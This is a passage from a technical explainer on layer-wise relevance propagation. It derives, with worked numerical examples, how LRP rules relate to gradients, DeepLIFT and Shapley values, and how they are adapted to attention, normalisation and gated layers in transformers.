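It also starts from 1 and uses the same weights in the same order. The only difference is at the activation function, where the chain rule uses the slope $g'(z_j)$ and LRP uses the ratio of output to input, $g(z_j)/z_j$. For a ReLU the two are equal. If $z_j$ is positive, the output equals the input and both are 1. If $z_j$ is negative, the output is zero and both are 0. In a ReLU network, therefore,

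$$\rho_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This product is itself an explanation method, called gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove the equality by induction from the output downwards and say that two papers from 2016 had already proved it for ReLUs. The biases are part of $z_j$, so the proof also covers networks with biases, although Sarpong and Commey state the equality only for networks without them.

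In the example network from the previous section, $f = 3\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, -x_1 + 3x_2)$, both ReLUs are active at (2, 1). The coefficients are

$$\rho_1 = 3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-1) = 2, \qquad \rho_2 = 3\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 3 = 0$$

Multiplying by the inputs gives the same relevances, (4, 0), as the layer-by-layer calculation. The basic rule therefore needs no special software for a ReLU network, because any deep learning library can compute the gradient.

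The proof omits the stabiliser $\varepsilon$. With the epsilon rule, each factor becomes $g(z_j)/(z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j))$, which is less than 1 for an active ReLU. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factors in the example are 1/2 for the hidden neurons and 4/5 for the output, so the coefficients shrink from (2, 0) to (0.8, 0).

### Other rules as altered gradients

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule changes more than the factor at the activation function. Suppose that the activations are not negative and that there are no biases, and write $z_j^+ = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}^+$ for the sum of the positive contributions to neuron $j$. Then

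$$\rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij}^+\,\frac{a_j}{z_j^+}\,\rho_j$$

Negative weights drop out, and each active ReLU has a factor between 0 and 1 instead of a slope of 1. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, interpret the factor as the share of a neuron's positive input that is left after the negative input has cancelled some of it. In the example, $h_1$ receives 2 and −1, so half of its positive input is left, and $h_2$ receives 3 and −2, so a third is left. The coefficients are

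$$\rho_1 = 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 1.5, \qquad \rho_2 = 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 = 1$$

These are not the gradient of the network. They are the gradient of another network that returns the same values at this input. Arras and colleagues prove this by rewriting each neuron's sum as

$$\hat z_j = z_j^+ \cdot \left[\frac{z_j}{z_j^+}\right]_{\text{const}}$$

In the forward pass $z_j^+$ cancels and nothing changes. In the backward pass, the software treats the bracket as a fixed number, so the slope of $\hat z_j$ with respect to $a_i$ is $w_{ij}^+ z_j / z_j^+$. If the relevance of neuron $j$ is $\hat z_j$ times the gradient at $\hat z_j$, that gradient is $R_j/z_j$. Multiplying the activation, the slope and the gradient gives

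$$a_i \cdot w_{ij}^+\,\frac{z_j}{z_j^+} \cdot \frac{R_j}{z_j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\,R_j$$

which is the message of the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. The identity rule for activation functions works in the same way. Arras and colleagues replace $g(z)$ with $z\cdot[g(z)/z]_{\text{const}}$, whose backward slope is the ratio $g(z)/z$.

In PyTorch, a single command, `detach`, holds a quantity constant in this way. The method has practical advantages over computing relevances explicitly. With the basic rule, the backward pass through a linear layer contains no division, so it needs no stabiliser. Arras and colleagues also found that their implementation of an LRP variant for transformers was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that replaces every layer's backward function.

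Each step of the backward pass is linear in the relevances that arrive from above, so the whole pass is a product of matrices. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) uses this form and calls a method relevance-conserving if every column of each matrix sums to 1. For the hidden layer of the example, the basic rule gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} R_1 \\ R_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

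An altered gradient has a cost that the true gradient avoids. The true gradient depends only on the function that the network computes, while an altered one also depends on how the network computes it. For non-negative inputs, the network

$$f = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\,x_2)$$

always returns $x_1$. At the input (2, 1) the basic rule assigns relevances of 2 and 0. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule discards the second ReLU, because its contribution to the output is negative, and divides the score of 2 between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1. The second input receives 0.67 although changing it has no effect on the output. For a network that computes $\max(0, x_1)$ directly, the same rule gives 2 and 0. Sarpong and Commey call the property that fails here implementation invariance, meaning that models with identical behaviour receive identical attributions.

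### Smooth activation functions

Many language models use smooth relatives of the ReLU. Two common ones are

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For these functions the ratio $g(z)/z$ and the slope $g'(z)$ differ, so even the basic rule no longer gives the gradient. For the GELU the ratio is $\Phi(z)$, while the slope has a second term and is $\Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z)$.

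| Input $z$ | GELU, ratio used by LRP | GELU, true slope | SiLU, ratio used by LRP | SiLU, true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The difference is modest for positive sums, but for negative ones it can reverse the coefficient's sign. If a GELU's input is −1, a small increase in that input lowers the output, yet LRP multiplies the coefficient by a positive number.

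On a graph of $g$, the slope is the steepness of the tangent at $z$, and the ratio is the steepness of the straight line from the origin to the curve at $z$. Ancona and colleagues note that if $g(0) = 0$, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. Multiplying the ratio by $z$ therefore gives the exact change in the neuron's output when its sum falls to zero, while the slope describes a very small change. For the saturated hyperbolic tangent from the previous section, the ratio is 0.33 although the slope is almost zero, so the ratio still reflects the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use $\rho$ in place of the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another, which is usually a large change.

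The ratio of output to input can be interpreted as an average slope only if $g(0) = 0$, which rules out the logistic sigmoid. For a sum of 0.01, the sigmoid's ratio is about 50, while its slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids and concentrated the relevance on a few inputs.

### Two surrogates from one backward pass

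The coefficients and the relevances define two linear functions. Both need a constant term for the part of the score that did not reach the inputs, either because biases took it or because a stabiliser removed it:

$$c = f(x) - \sum_i R_i$$

The surrogate over input values takes numerical inputs $u_i$, which may differ from the actual inputs $x_i$:

$$\hat f_{\text{values}}(u) = c + \sum_i \rho_i\,u_i$$

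Its coefficient $\rho_i$ is the change in the surrogate when input $i$ rises by one unit. The surrogate over token presence instead has a variable $m_i$ for each input, which is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$\hat f_{\text{presence}}(m) = c + \sum_i R_i\,m_i$$

We get the second function from the first by setting $u_i = m_i x_i$, where $m_i$ is 1 if input $i$ keeps its value and 0 if it becomes zero. The coefficient of $m_i$ is $R_i$, the amount by which the surrogate falls when input $i$ is set to zero. In a text, a single variable $m_t$ keeps or zeroes all the embedding numbers of token $t$ together, and its coefficient is the sum of those numbers' relevances.

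The word "coefficient" therefore has two meanings in this literature, corresponding to the weight and the contribution in a linear classifier. An input of zero has zero relevance, however large its $\rho_i$ is. The surrogate over input values may predict a large effect from increasing that input, but the input has no effect in the surrogate over presence.

The example network has no biases, so $c = 0$ if the rule conserves relevance:

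| Rule | Surrogate over input values | Surrogate over presence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2u_1$ | $4m_1$ |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | $1.5u_1 + u_2$ | $3m_1 + m_2$ |

All four functions return 4 for the actual input because the definition of $c$ makes every surrogate agree with the network there. But agreement at one point gives only one equation for all the coefficients. In the example, the equation is $2\rho_1 + \rho_2 = 4$, which (2, 0) and (1.5, 1) satisfy, as do (0, 4) and infinitely many other pairs. The propagation rule determines which pair is used.

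In a ReLU network, the basic rule's coefficients are the true slopes. In the example, both ReLUs stay active as long as $x_1$ lies between $x_2$ and $3x_2$. The network computes $2x_1$ throughout that region, so the basic rule's surrogate is exact there. At (2.5, 1), the network and this surrogate both return 5. The alpha-1-beta-0 surrogate returns 4.75, because its coefficients were right only for (2, 1). A new backward pass at (2.5, 1) gives the coefficients (1.8, 0.5), with which the surrogate again returns 5.

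Even correct slopes do not guarantee anything about the model's behaviour outside the region. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves more generally that, without further assumptions about a differentiable model, its gradient at one input does not constrain its behaviour on the rest of the data. For any finite sample of other points, one can construct a second function with the same values at those points and a different, freely chosen gradient at the explained input.

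### What the surrogates predict when an input is removed

Readers of a heatmap often assume that removing an input with high relevance would lower the score by about that amount. But LRP does not simulate removal, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, leave it out of their list of methods that do. In the example we can set inputs to zero and check the prediction directly:

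| Inputs present | Network | Basic rule's surrogate | Alpha-1-beta-0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| only $x_2$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| only $x_1$ | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 1, whereas the basic rule predicts a fall of 4 and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule a fall of 3. Removing $x_2$ raises the score by 2, but the basic rule predicts no change and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule predicts a fall of 1. Both rules rank $x_1$ far above $x_2$, although removing $x_2$ has the larger effect.

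The errors arise because each removal switches a ReLU. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing an input as the input's value times the average slope between zero and that value, with the other inputs unchanged. As $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2 while $x_2 = 1$, the slope is −1 for the first half, when $h_1$ is off, and 2 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the true effect of 1. The basic rule uses the end-point slope of 2 for the entire distance. For $x_2$, the slope is −3 until $h_2$ switches on at $x_2 = 2/3$ and 0 after that, so the average is −2.

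As with the product $x_1 x_2$ in the first section, no choice of coefficients is right for every combination of inputs. The network returns a score of 6 for $x_1$ alone, 3 for $x_2$ alone and 4 for both together, but an additive model that is right about each input alone would predict 9 for both. Ancona and colleagues state the general limit using a property they call sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if the attributions of any $n$ inputs add up to the change in the score when all of them are removed. They prove that LRP with the epsilon rule and four other methods satisfy it for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. One very shallow sentiment classifier in their experiments came close to that condition.

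### The zero reference

Lundberg and Lee include LRP among the methods whose explanation is an additive model over ones and zeros, and say that a zero means an input value of zero. Their argument goes through DeepLIFT, a related method that runs the network a second time on a reference input and explains the difference between the two runs. At each activation function, DeepLIFT uses the factor

$$\frac{g(z_j) - g(\bar z_j)}{z_j - \bar z_j}$$

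where $\bar z_j$ is the neuron's sum in the reference run. If $\bar z_j$ and $g(\bar z_j)$ are both zero, this becomes LRP's ratio $g(z_j)/z_j$. Lundberg and Lee therefore describe LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed at zero.

Any coefficients can satisfy the additive form, because the constant can make up any difference between their sum and the score. The claim about zero is stronger, since it implies that the constant is the network's output when every input is zero. According to Ancona and colleagues, LRP with the epsilon rule equals DeepLIFT with a zero input as reference if the network has no biases and its activation functions return zero for zero. In such a network, a zero input produces zero in every neuron, and the surrogate matches the network's output both when all inputs are absent and when all are present.

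Biases break the equality. Suppose $h_1$ in the example has a bias of −0.5, so that

$$f = 3\max(0,\,x_1 - x_2 - 0.5) + \max(0,\,-x_1 + 3x_2)$$

At (2, 1) the score is 2.5. Both ReLUs are still active, so the basic rule gives the same coefficients, (2, 0), and relevances, (4, 0), as before. The relevances sum to 1.5 more than the score, so the surrogate's constant must be −1.5. The surrogate therefore returns −1.5 for a zero input, which is supposed to be its reference, while the network returns 0 because the bias keeps $h_1$ inactive.

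DeepLIFT with a zero reference accounts for the bias. In the reference run the sum at $h_1$ is −0.5, so the factor there is $(0.5 - 0)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. This changes the attributions to 1 and 1.5, which add up to the difference between the two outputs. The basic rule gives all the relevance to $x_1$, while DeepLIFT gives the larger share to $x_2$. A bias can therefore matter even if it is small compared with the inputs, so LRP can safely be described as a comparison with an all-zero input only for networks without biases.

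### Why LRP does not give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee also prove that only one additive explanation satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that an input missing from the original receives no credit. The second, consistency, requires that an input receive at least as much credit in one model as in another if its effect is at least as large there, whichever other inputs are present.

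The unique solution is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages over all orders. With $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the inputs in set $S$ are present, and $M$ for the number of inputs,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the original example, without the bias, adding $x_1$ first raises the score from 0 to 6, and adding it second raises the score from 3 to 4. These changes of 6 and 1 average 3.5. For $x_2$, the changes are 3 and −2, which average 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore (3.5, 0.5), compared with (4, 0) under the basic rule and (3, 1) under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

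The separate effects of the inputs are 6 and 3, which together exceed the joint score by 5. All three explanations subtract this excess, but they divide it differently between the inputs. The Shapley value subtracts 2.5 from each. The basic rule subtracts 2 from $x_1$ and 3 from $x_2$, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule subtracts 3 and 2. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes gradient times input as a first-order approximation that does not fully account for such interactions, and shows that the epsilon rule has the same limitation in ReLU networks. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also finds that gradient times input and the epsilon rule treat interactions identically.

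In a network without biases, a conserving rule satisfies local accuracy. If its results differ from the Shapley values, it must therefore violate consistency. A second network makes the violation visible:

$$f' = \max(0,\,3x_1 - 4x_2) + \max(0,\,-0.5x_1 + 3x_2)$$

The network $f'$ returns 4 at (2, 1), 6 without $x_2$, 3 without $x_1$ and 0 without either, as the first network does. Consistency therefore requires each input to get the same credit in both networks, and the Shapley values are the same. But the slopes of $f'$ at (2, 1) are 2.5 and −1, so the basic rule gives relevances of 5 and −1, compared with 4 and 0 for the first network. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives 2 and 2, compared with 3 and 1. The relevances differ because LRP depends on the network's weights and activations at the unaltered input, whereas Shapley values depend only on what the network returns when inputs are removed.

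The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ gave (3.5, 0.5) in the previous section, which matches the Shapley values only by coincidence. For the same network at the input (3, 2), the rule gives (3.5, 2.5), while the Shapley values are (4.5, 1.5).

The failure of consistency matters if a user wants LRP scores to stand in for the effects of removing features, because no theorem guarantees that they do. It may not matter for understanding how the network processed the actual input. Computing Shapley values exactly takes up to $2^M$ runs of the network, many of them on unusual inputs with most features missing, and a user may not care about the network's output in those cases.

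### Where a ReLU switches

Within a region where no ReLU switches, the basic rule's coefficients are constant. At the boundary they jump, even though the network's output is continuous. In the example, $h_1$ switches on when $x_1$ rises above $x_2$:

| Input | Score | Relevances, basic rule | Relevances, alpha-1-beta-0 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1) | 2.01 | (−0.99, 3) | (0, 2.01) |
| (1.01, 1) | 2.02 | (2.02, 0) | (0.03, 1.99) |

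The score changes by 0.01, but under the basic rule $x_1$ turns from evidence against the score into all of the evidence for it.

The jump comes from the division by $z_j$. Just above the boundary, the relevance of $h_1$ is three times its tiny sum. The basic rule divides this relevance by the same tiny sum and multiplies it by the individual contributions, which are about 1 and −1. The messages are therefore close to 3 and −3 however small the sum is. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this holds in general. When a single ReLU $v$ switches on, the relevance of input $i$ jumps by

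$$\Delta_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_v}$$

and the jumps of all inputs, counting biases as inputs, add up to zero. The size of a jump depends on how large the contributions are that cancel at the neuron, and a smaller change to the input does not reduce it. Under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, the relevances stay continuous at such a boundary, because no message can exceed the relevance of the neuron that sends it, and that relevance approaches zero.

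A large network has many ReLUs close to their switching points. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16, an image network, the basic rule's relevances changed by 1.5%. With the other rules they tested, the relevances changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule is therefore more stable than the basic rule, but it doesn't give the correct local slopes. This stability doesn't extend to max pooling with winner-take-all, where the relevances from any rule can jump when a different activation becomes the largest.

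### Surrogates fitted over a neighbourhood

LRP obtains its surrogate from rules for individual layers, whereas LIME fits one to the network's outputs around $x$. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalise the idea behind LIME as

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $g$ ranges over linear functions, $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ and $f$ differ on the disturbed input. They show that eight common methods fit this definition and differ only in $\xi$ and $\ell$. LIME's loss compares outputs, while the plain gradient corresponds to very small random noise and a loss that compares slopes.

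Gradient times input is also among the eight. Its neighbourhood consists of copies of $x$ multiplied by a common factor just below 1, which form a short piece of the line from zero to $x$. The basic rule has the same neighbourhood in a ReLU network. If the network has no biases, scaling the input never switches a ReLU, and the surrogate is exact along the entire line. The surrogate of any other conserving rule is also exact there, because the surrogate and the network's output both scale in proportion to the input. Exactness along the line is therefore no reason to prefer one rule's coefficients over another's. Removing a single input gives a point off the line, where the surrogate may not be exact.

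LRP itself is not one of the eight methods, and Han and colleagues list DeepLIFT among those that do not fit the definition. A user of the alpha-1-beta-0 or gamma rule cannot look up the neighbourhood in which the surrogate is supposed to be accurate.

Even a fitted surrogate is reliable only in its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that any surrogate accurate on one neighbourhood has, on some other neighbourhood, an error at least as large as the distance between the network and the best linear function. They tested this in practice on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set these features to zero, the methods whose scores include the input value, such as LIME and gradient times input, identified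 unimportant features best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and its smoothed version did better. This matches the two surrogates, since relevances describe the effect of a feature being present, while $\rho$ describes the effect of changing its value.

A fitted surrogate may also disagree with the network at $x$. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the two to agree there, a constraint they call anchoring, and minimise the error over a stated neighbourhood subject to it. They describe each input by features with values +1 and −1. The probability of a neighbouring input falls exponentially with the number of features that differ from $x$, at a rate the user chooses. The user also limits how many coefficients may be non-zero. In their experiments, LIME's output systematically differed from the network's at the explained input. LIME sometimes had a lower average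 error over the neighbourhood than the anchored models, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to its not having to satisfy the constraint.

The example network has the same trade-off. The table compares surrogates over presence on the four combinations of inputs, with equal weight for each:

| Surrogate | Constant | Coefficients | Prediction with both present (network: 4) | Sum of squared errors |
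|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 rule | 0 | 3, 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Regression, exact when both inputs are present or both absent | 0 | 3.5, 0.5 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Regression without constraints | 1.25 | 3.5, 0.5 | 5.25 | 6.25 |

The constrained regression returns the Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee proved a suitably weighted regression always does. It is only slightly more accurate than the two LRP surrogates, because the interaction between the inputs limits every additive model that has to be exact at both the baseline and the input being explained. Dropping the constraints halves the total error, but the surrogate then no longer matches the prediction it should explain, returning 5.25 instead.

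## Which parts of a transformer are held constant

A transformer represents each token by a vector and updates the vectors in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Normalisation layers rescale the vectors, and residual connections add each layer's input to its output. The rules described so far work for the feed-forward network and the residual connections, but fail for attention and normalisation.

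### Why the earlier rules fail

An attention layer first applies three linear maps to each token's vector, which give a query, a key and a value. To update a token, an attention head compares that token's query $q$ with the keys $k_i$ of all the tokens it can draw on, and then takes a weighted average of their values $v_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{q^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{i'}}}, \qquad o = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

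Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The attention weights $p_i$ come from a softmax, so they sum to one. They depend on the input, as the values do, whereas the weights of an ordinary linear layer are fixed after training.

Gradient times input, which equals the basic rule in a ReLU network, doesn't conserve relevance in such a layer. A general fact about derivatives explains why. If multiplying all inputs of a function by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^n$, then

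$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = n f$$

For a linear layer without biases, $n = 1$, and the relevances add up to the output. For a product of two activations, $n = 2$, and the relevances add up to twice the output. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the output the same, so $n = 0$ and the relevances add up to zero.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove the result for LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

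$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}, \qquad \sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the epsilon rule. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through the layer.

The softmax poses a different problem because it returns $1/N$ for each token even when all $N$ scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, compare this part to a bias. Some earlier versions of LRP passed this part's relevance on to the scores, either with the identity rule or by dividing it equally. This fails when a score's terms cancel to zero, because the next step of the backward pass then divides a nonzero relevance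 by almost zero. In one example from a language model, Achtibat and colleagues found that these methods produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while relevances from rules that avoid the problem stayed between −4 and 4.

### Attention weights and denominators as fixed numbers

Ali and colleagues solve these problems by holding two things constant in the backward pass, namely the attention weights and the denominator of each normalisation layer. Everything else in the block is then linear or already has a rule. The table follows relevance from the end of a block back to its start, for a block that normalises the input of each layer:

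| Operation | Held constant | Linear map that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Residual addition, $x + h$ | nothing | the sum |
| Feed-forward network, linear layers | nothing | the trained weights |
| Feed-forward network, activation function | the ratio $g(z)/z$ | multiplication by that ratio |
| Normalisation | the denominator | subtracting the mean, then multiplying by a fixed number |
| Residual addition | nothing | the sum |
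| Attention, output projection | nothing | the trained weights |
| Attention, average of the values | the weights $p_i$ | an average with fixed weights |
| Attention, softmax, queries and keys | the whole calculation | none, so relevance is zero |
| Attention, value projection | nothing | the trained weights |
| Normalisation | the denominator | as above |

At a residual addition, the two terms share the relevance in proportion to their values, so they have the same propagation coefficient. For LayerNorm, the remaining map is

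$$y = \alpha\,C x, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is one over the fixed denominator, $N$ is the number of values averaged, and $C$ subtracts the mean. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use instead, does not subtract the mean, so only the multiplication remains. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same treatment from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference point. They still apply the epsilon rule to the linear steps of LayerNorm.

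In the attention layer, the basic rule for linear layers gives

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'j}\,v_{i'}}\,R(o_j)$$

separately for each dimension of the values. The sum runs over all tokens $j$ whose update draws on token $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the weight of token $i$ in that update. The software only has to detach the weights and denominators and then compute gradient times input, as described in the previous section.

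Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two transformers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With their rules, the relevances summed to the output score except for small differences, which they attribute to biases. With plain gradient times input on the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the score. They also tested the attention rule and the normalisation rule separately, and the normalisation rule improved the ranking of the most relevant inputs more on all nine datasets. According to Arras and colleagues, some early implementations did not pass relevance through the activation functions of the feed-forward networks, and the first complete implementation appeared only in 2023.

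### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues keep the normalisation rule but do not hold the attention weights constant. Their method, AttnLRP, needs a rule for products and one for the softmax. For a product $z = ab$, each factor receives half of the relevance:

$$R_a = R_b = \tfrac{1}{2} R_z$$

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product follows from the Shapley value with zero as the baseline. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so both are equally necessary and get equal credit. Plain gradient times input would give each factor the full relevance, so halving each share keeps the total correct.

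The average of the values is a sum of products. AttnLRP therefore first divides the relevance of each output among the terms $p_i v_i$ with the epsilon rule, and then halves each term's share. For a single head output with several dimensions $m$, this gives

$$R(p_i) = \sum_m \frac{p_i\,v_{im}}{2\,o_m + \varepsilon}\,R(o_m)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again the stabiliser of the epsilon rule. The values receive the other half. The attention scores $s_i$ are also sums of products, so the same rule later splits their relevance between queries and keys.

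For the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input:

$$R(s_i) = s_i\left(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_{i'} R(p_{i'})\right)$$

A score therefore receives positive relevance if it is positive and its weight has more than a proportional share of the relevance. A score of zero receives none, which prevents the explosion. The rule does not conserve relevance, because some relevance stays in the part of the softmax output that resembles a bias.

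Arras and colleagues also show how to halve the gradient of a product $ab$ without special backward functions. They replace the product with $\tfrac12 ab + [\tfrac12 ab]_{\text{const}}$, which has the same value but half the gradient.

### One head with two tokens

Suppose a model has read "Paris is", and one attention head is updating the vector of "is". To keep the arithmetic short, let queries, keys and values be single numbers, with no biases, and let the head's output be the score being explained. The query of "is" equals 1.

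| Token | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The output is $3.6 - 0.2 = 3.4$. If we hold the attention weights constant, the terms of this sum are the token relevances, 3.6 for "Paris" and −0.2 for "is".

AttnLRP gives the values half of each term, 1.8 and −0.1. The attention weights receive the same amounts, which add up to 1.7. The softmax rule then gives the score of "Paris" a relevance of

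$$2.2 \times (1.8 - 0.9 \times 1.7) = 0.59$$

The attention score of "is" is zero, so it receives no relevance. The attention score of "Paris" is the product of the query of "is" and the key of "Paris", so each token receives half of its relevance of 0.59. This brings "Paris" to $1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1$ and "is" to $-0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2$. About 1.1 is lost in the softmax, so the token relevances no longer add up to the score being explained.

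We can compare these results with how much the score falls when we set all of one token's numbers to zero. Zeroing "Paris" makes both attention weights 0.5 and the output −1. Zeroing "is" makes the query zero, so the weights are again 0.5, and the output is 2.

| Method | Paris | is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights held constant | 3.6 | −0.2 | 3.4 |
| AttnLRP | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Plain gradient times input | 4.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
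| Fall in the score on removal | 4.4 | 1.4 | not additive |

The token "is" raises the score, because its query directs the head to "Paris". Holding the attention weights constant gives it a negative relevance instead, because its value is negative. AttnLRP gives "is" the correct sign, but its relevances for both tokens are much too small. For "Paris", holding the weights constant comes closer to the effect of removing the token than AttnLRP does.

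Plain gradient times input is closest in this example, but its relevances add up to 2.4 more than the score. Ali and colleagues prove that, for centred inputs, this excess depends on twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values, weighted by the attention weights. Here the covariance is 1.19, and twice that rounds to the excess of 2.4. The covariance is positive because the token with the higher attention score also has the higher value. The excess differs between heads, so in a full network some heads would count for too much and others for too little.

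### What the surrogates leave out

When attention weights are held constant, the surrogate leaves out how they depend on the tokens. A token can influence the output through its value, but its query and key have no effect. In the surrogate, changing "is" to another word would change that token's contribution but leave the weight on "Paris" at 0.9. Achtibat and colleagues add that the model's output therefore can't be explained in terms of the neurons that compute queries and keys.

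Fixing the attention weights also hides the effect of one token taking attention weight from another. Suppose the two keys were swapped and the value of "is" were zero. The head would then give "Paris" a weight of only 0.1 and return 0.4. If the head could not attend to "is", it would return 4, so attending to "is" lowers the output by 3.6. With fixed weights, "is" still has a relevance of zero. AttnLRP gives it −0.4, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude than the true effect of −3.6.

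AttnLRP underestimates such effects most when nearly all the attention goes to one token, because the slope of the softmax approaches zero as one weight approaches one. If the key of "Paris" were 10 instead of 2.2, almost all the attention would go to "Paris" and the output would be 4.0. The query would receive a relevance of only 0.0007, although setting it to zero would reduce the output to 1. The values would still receive their half of the relevance, but nearly all of the other half would remain at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and recommend a higher softmax temperature, which flattens the distribution, when explaining class probabilities instead of logits. They consider saturation less serious inside attention because relevance still flows through the values.

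Both methods ignore how one activation affects others through a normalisation layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, so it turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (3, 0) into (1.41, 0). Replacing the 4 with 0 therefore raises the first output by two thirds, but the surrogate keeps the denominator fixed, so it predicts no change in that output. Doubling the whole vector doubles the layer's output in the surrogate but doesn't change it in the network.

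The better choice for attention seems to depend on the model. In tests by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3, while fixed attention weights did better on GPT-2, and they could not explain the difference. Achtibat and colleagues themselves found little difference on standard vision transformers. For these models, they recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters, and using the gamma rule in the linear layers outside attention to reduce noise.

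### Gated layers

Many language models, including Llama, have a product in the feed-forward network too:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The first factor acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens the second. Holding the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/z$ constant makes the activation function linear in $z$, but the result is still a product of two linear functions of $x$, which is not linear.

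As with attention, one can either hold the gate constant and send all relevance through the other factor, or halve the relevance. The first option is called the signal-take-all rule. Arras and colleagues trace both rules to earlier work on recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and use gates to control which information they keep.

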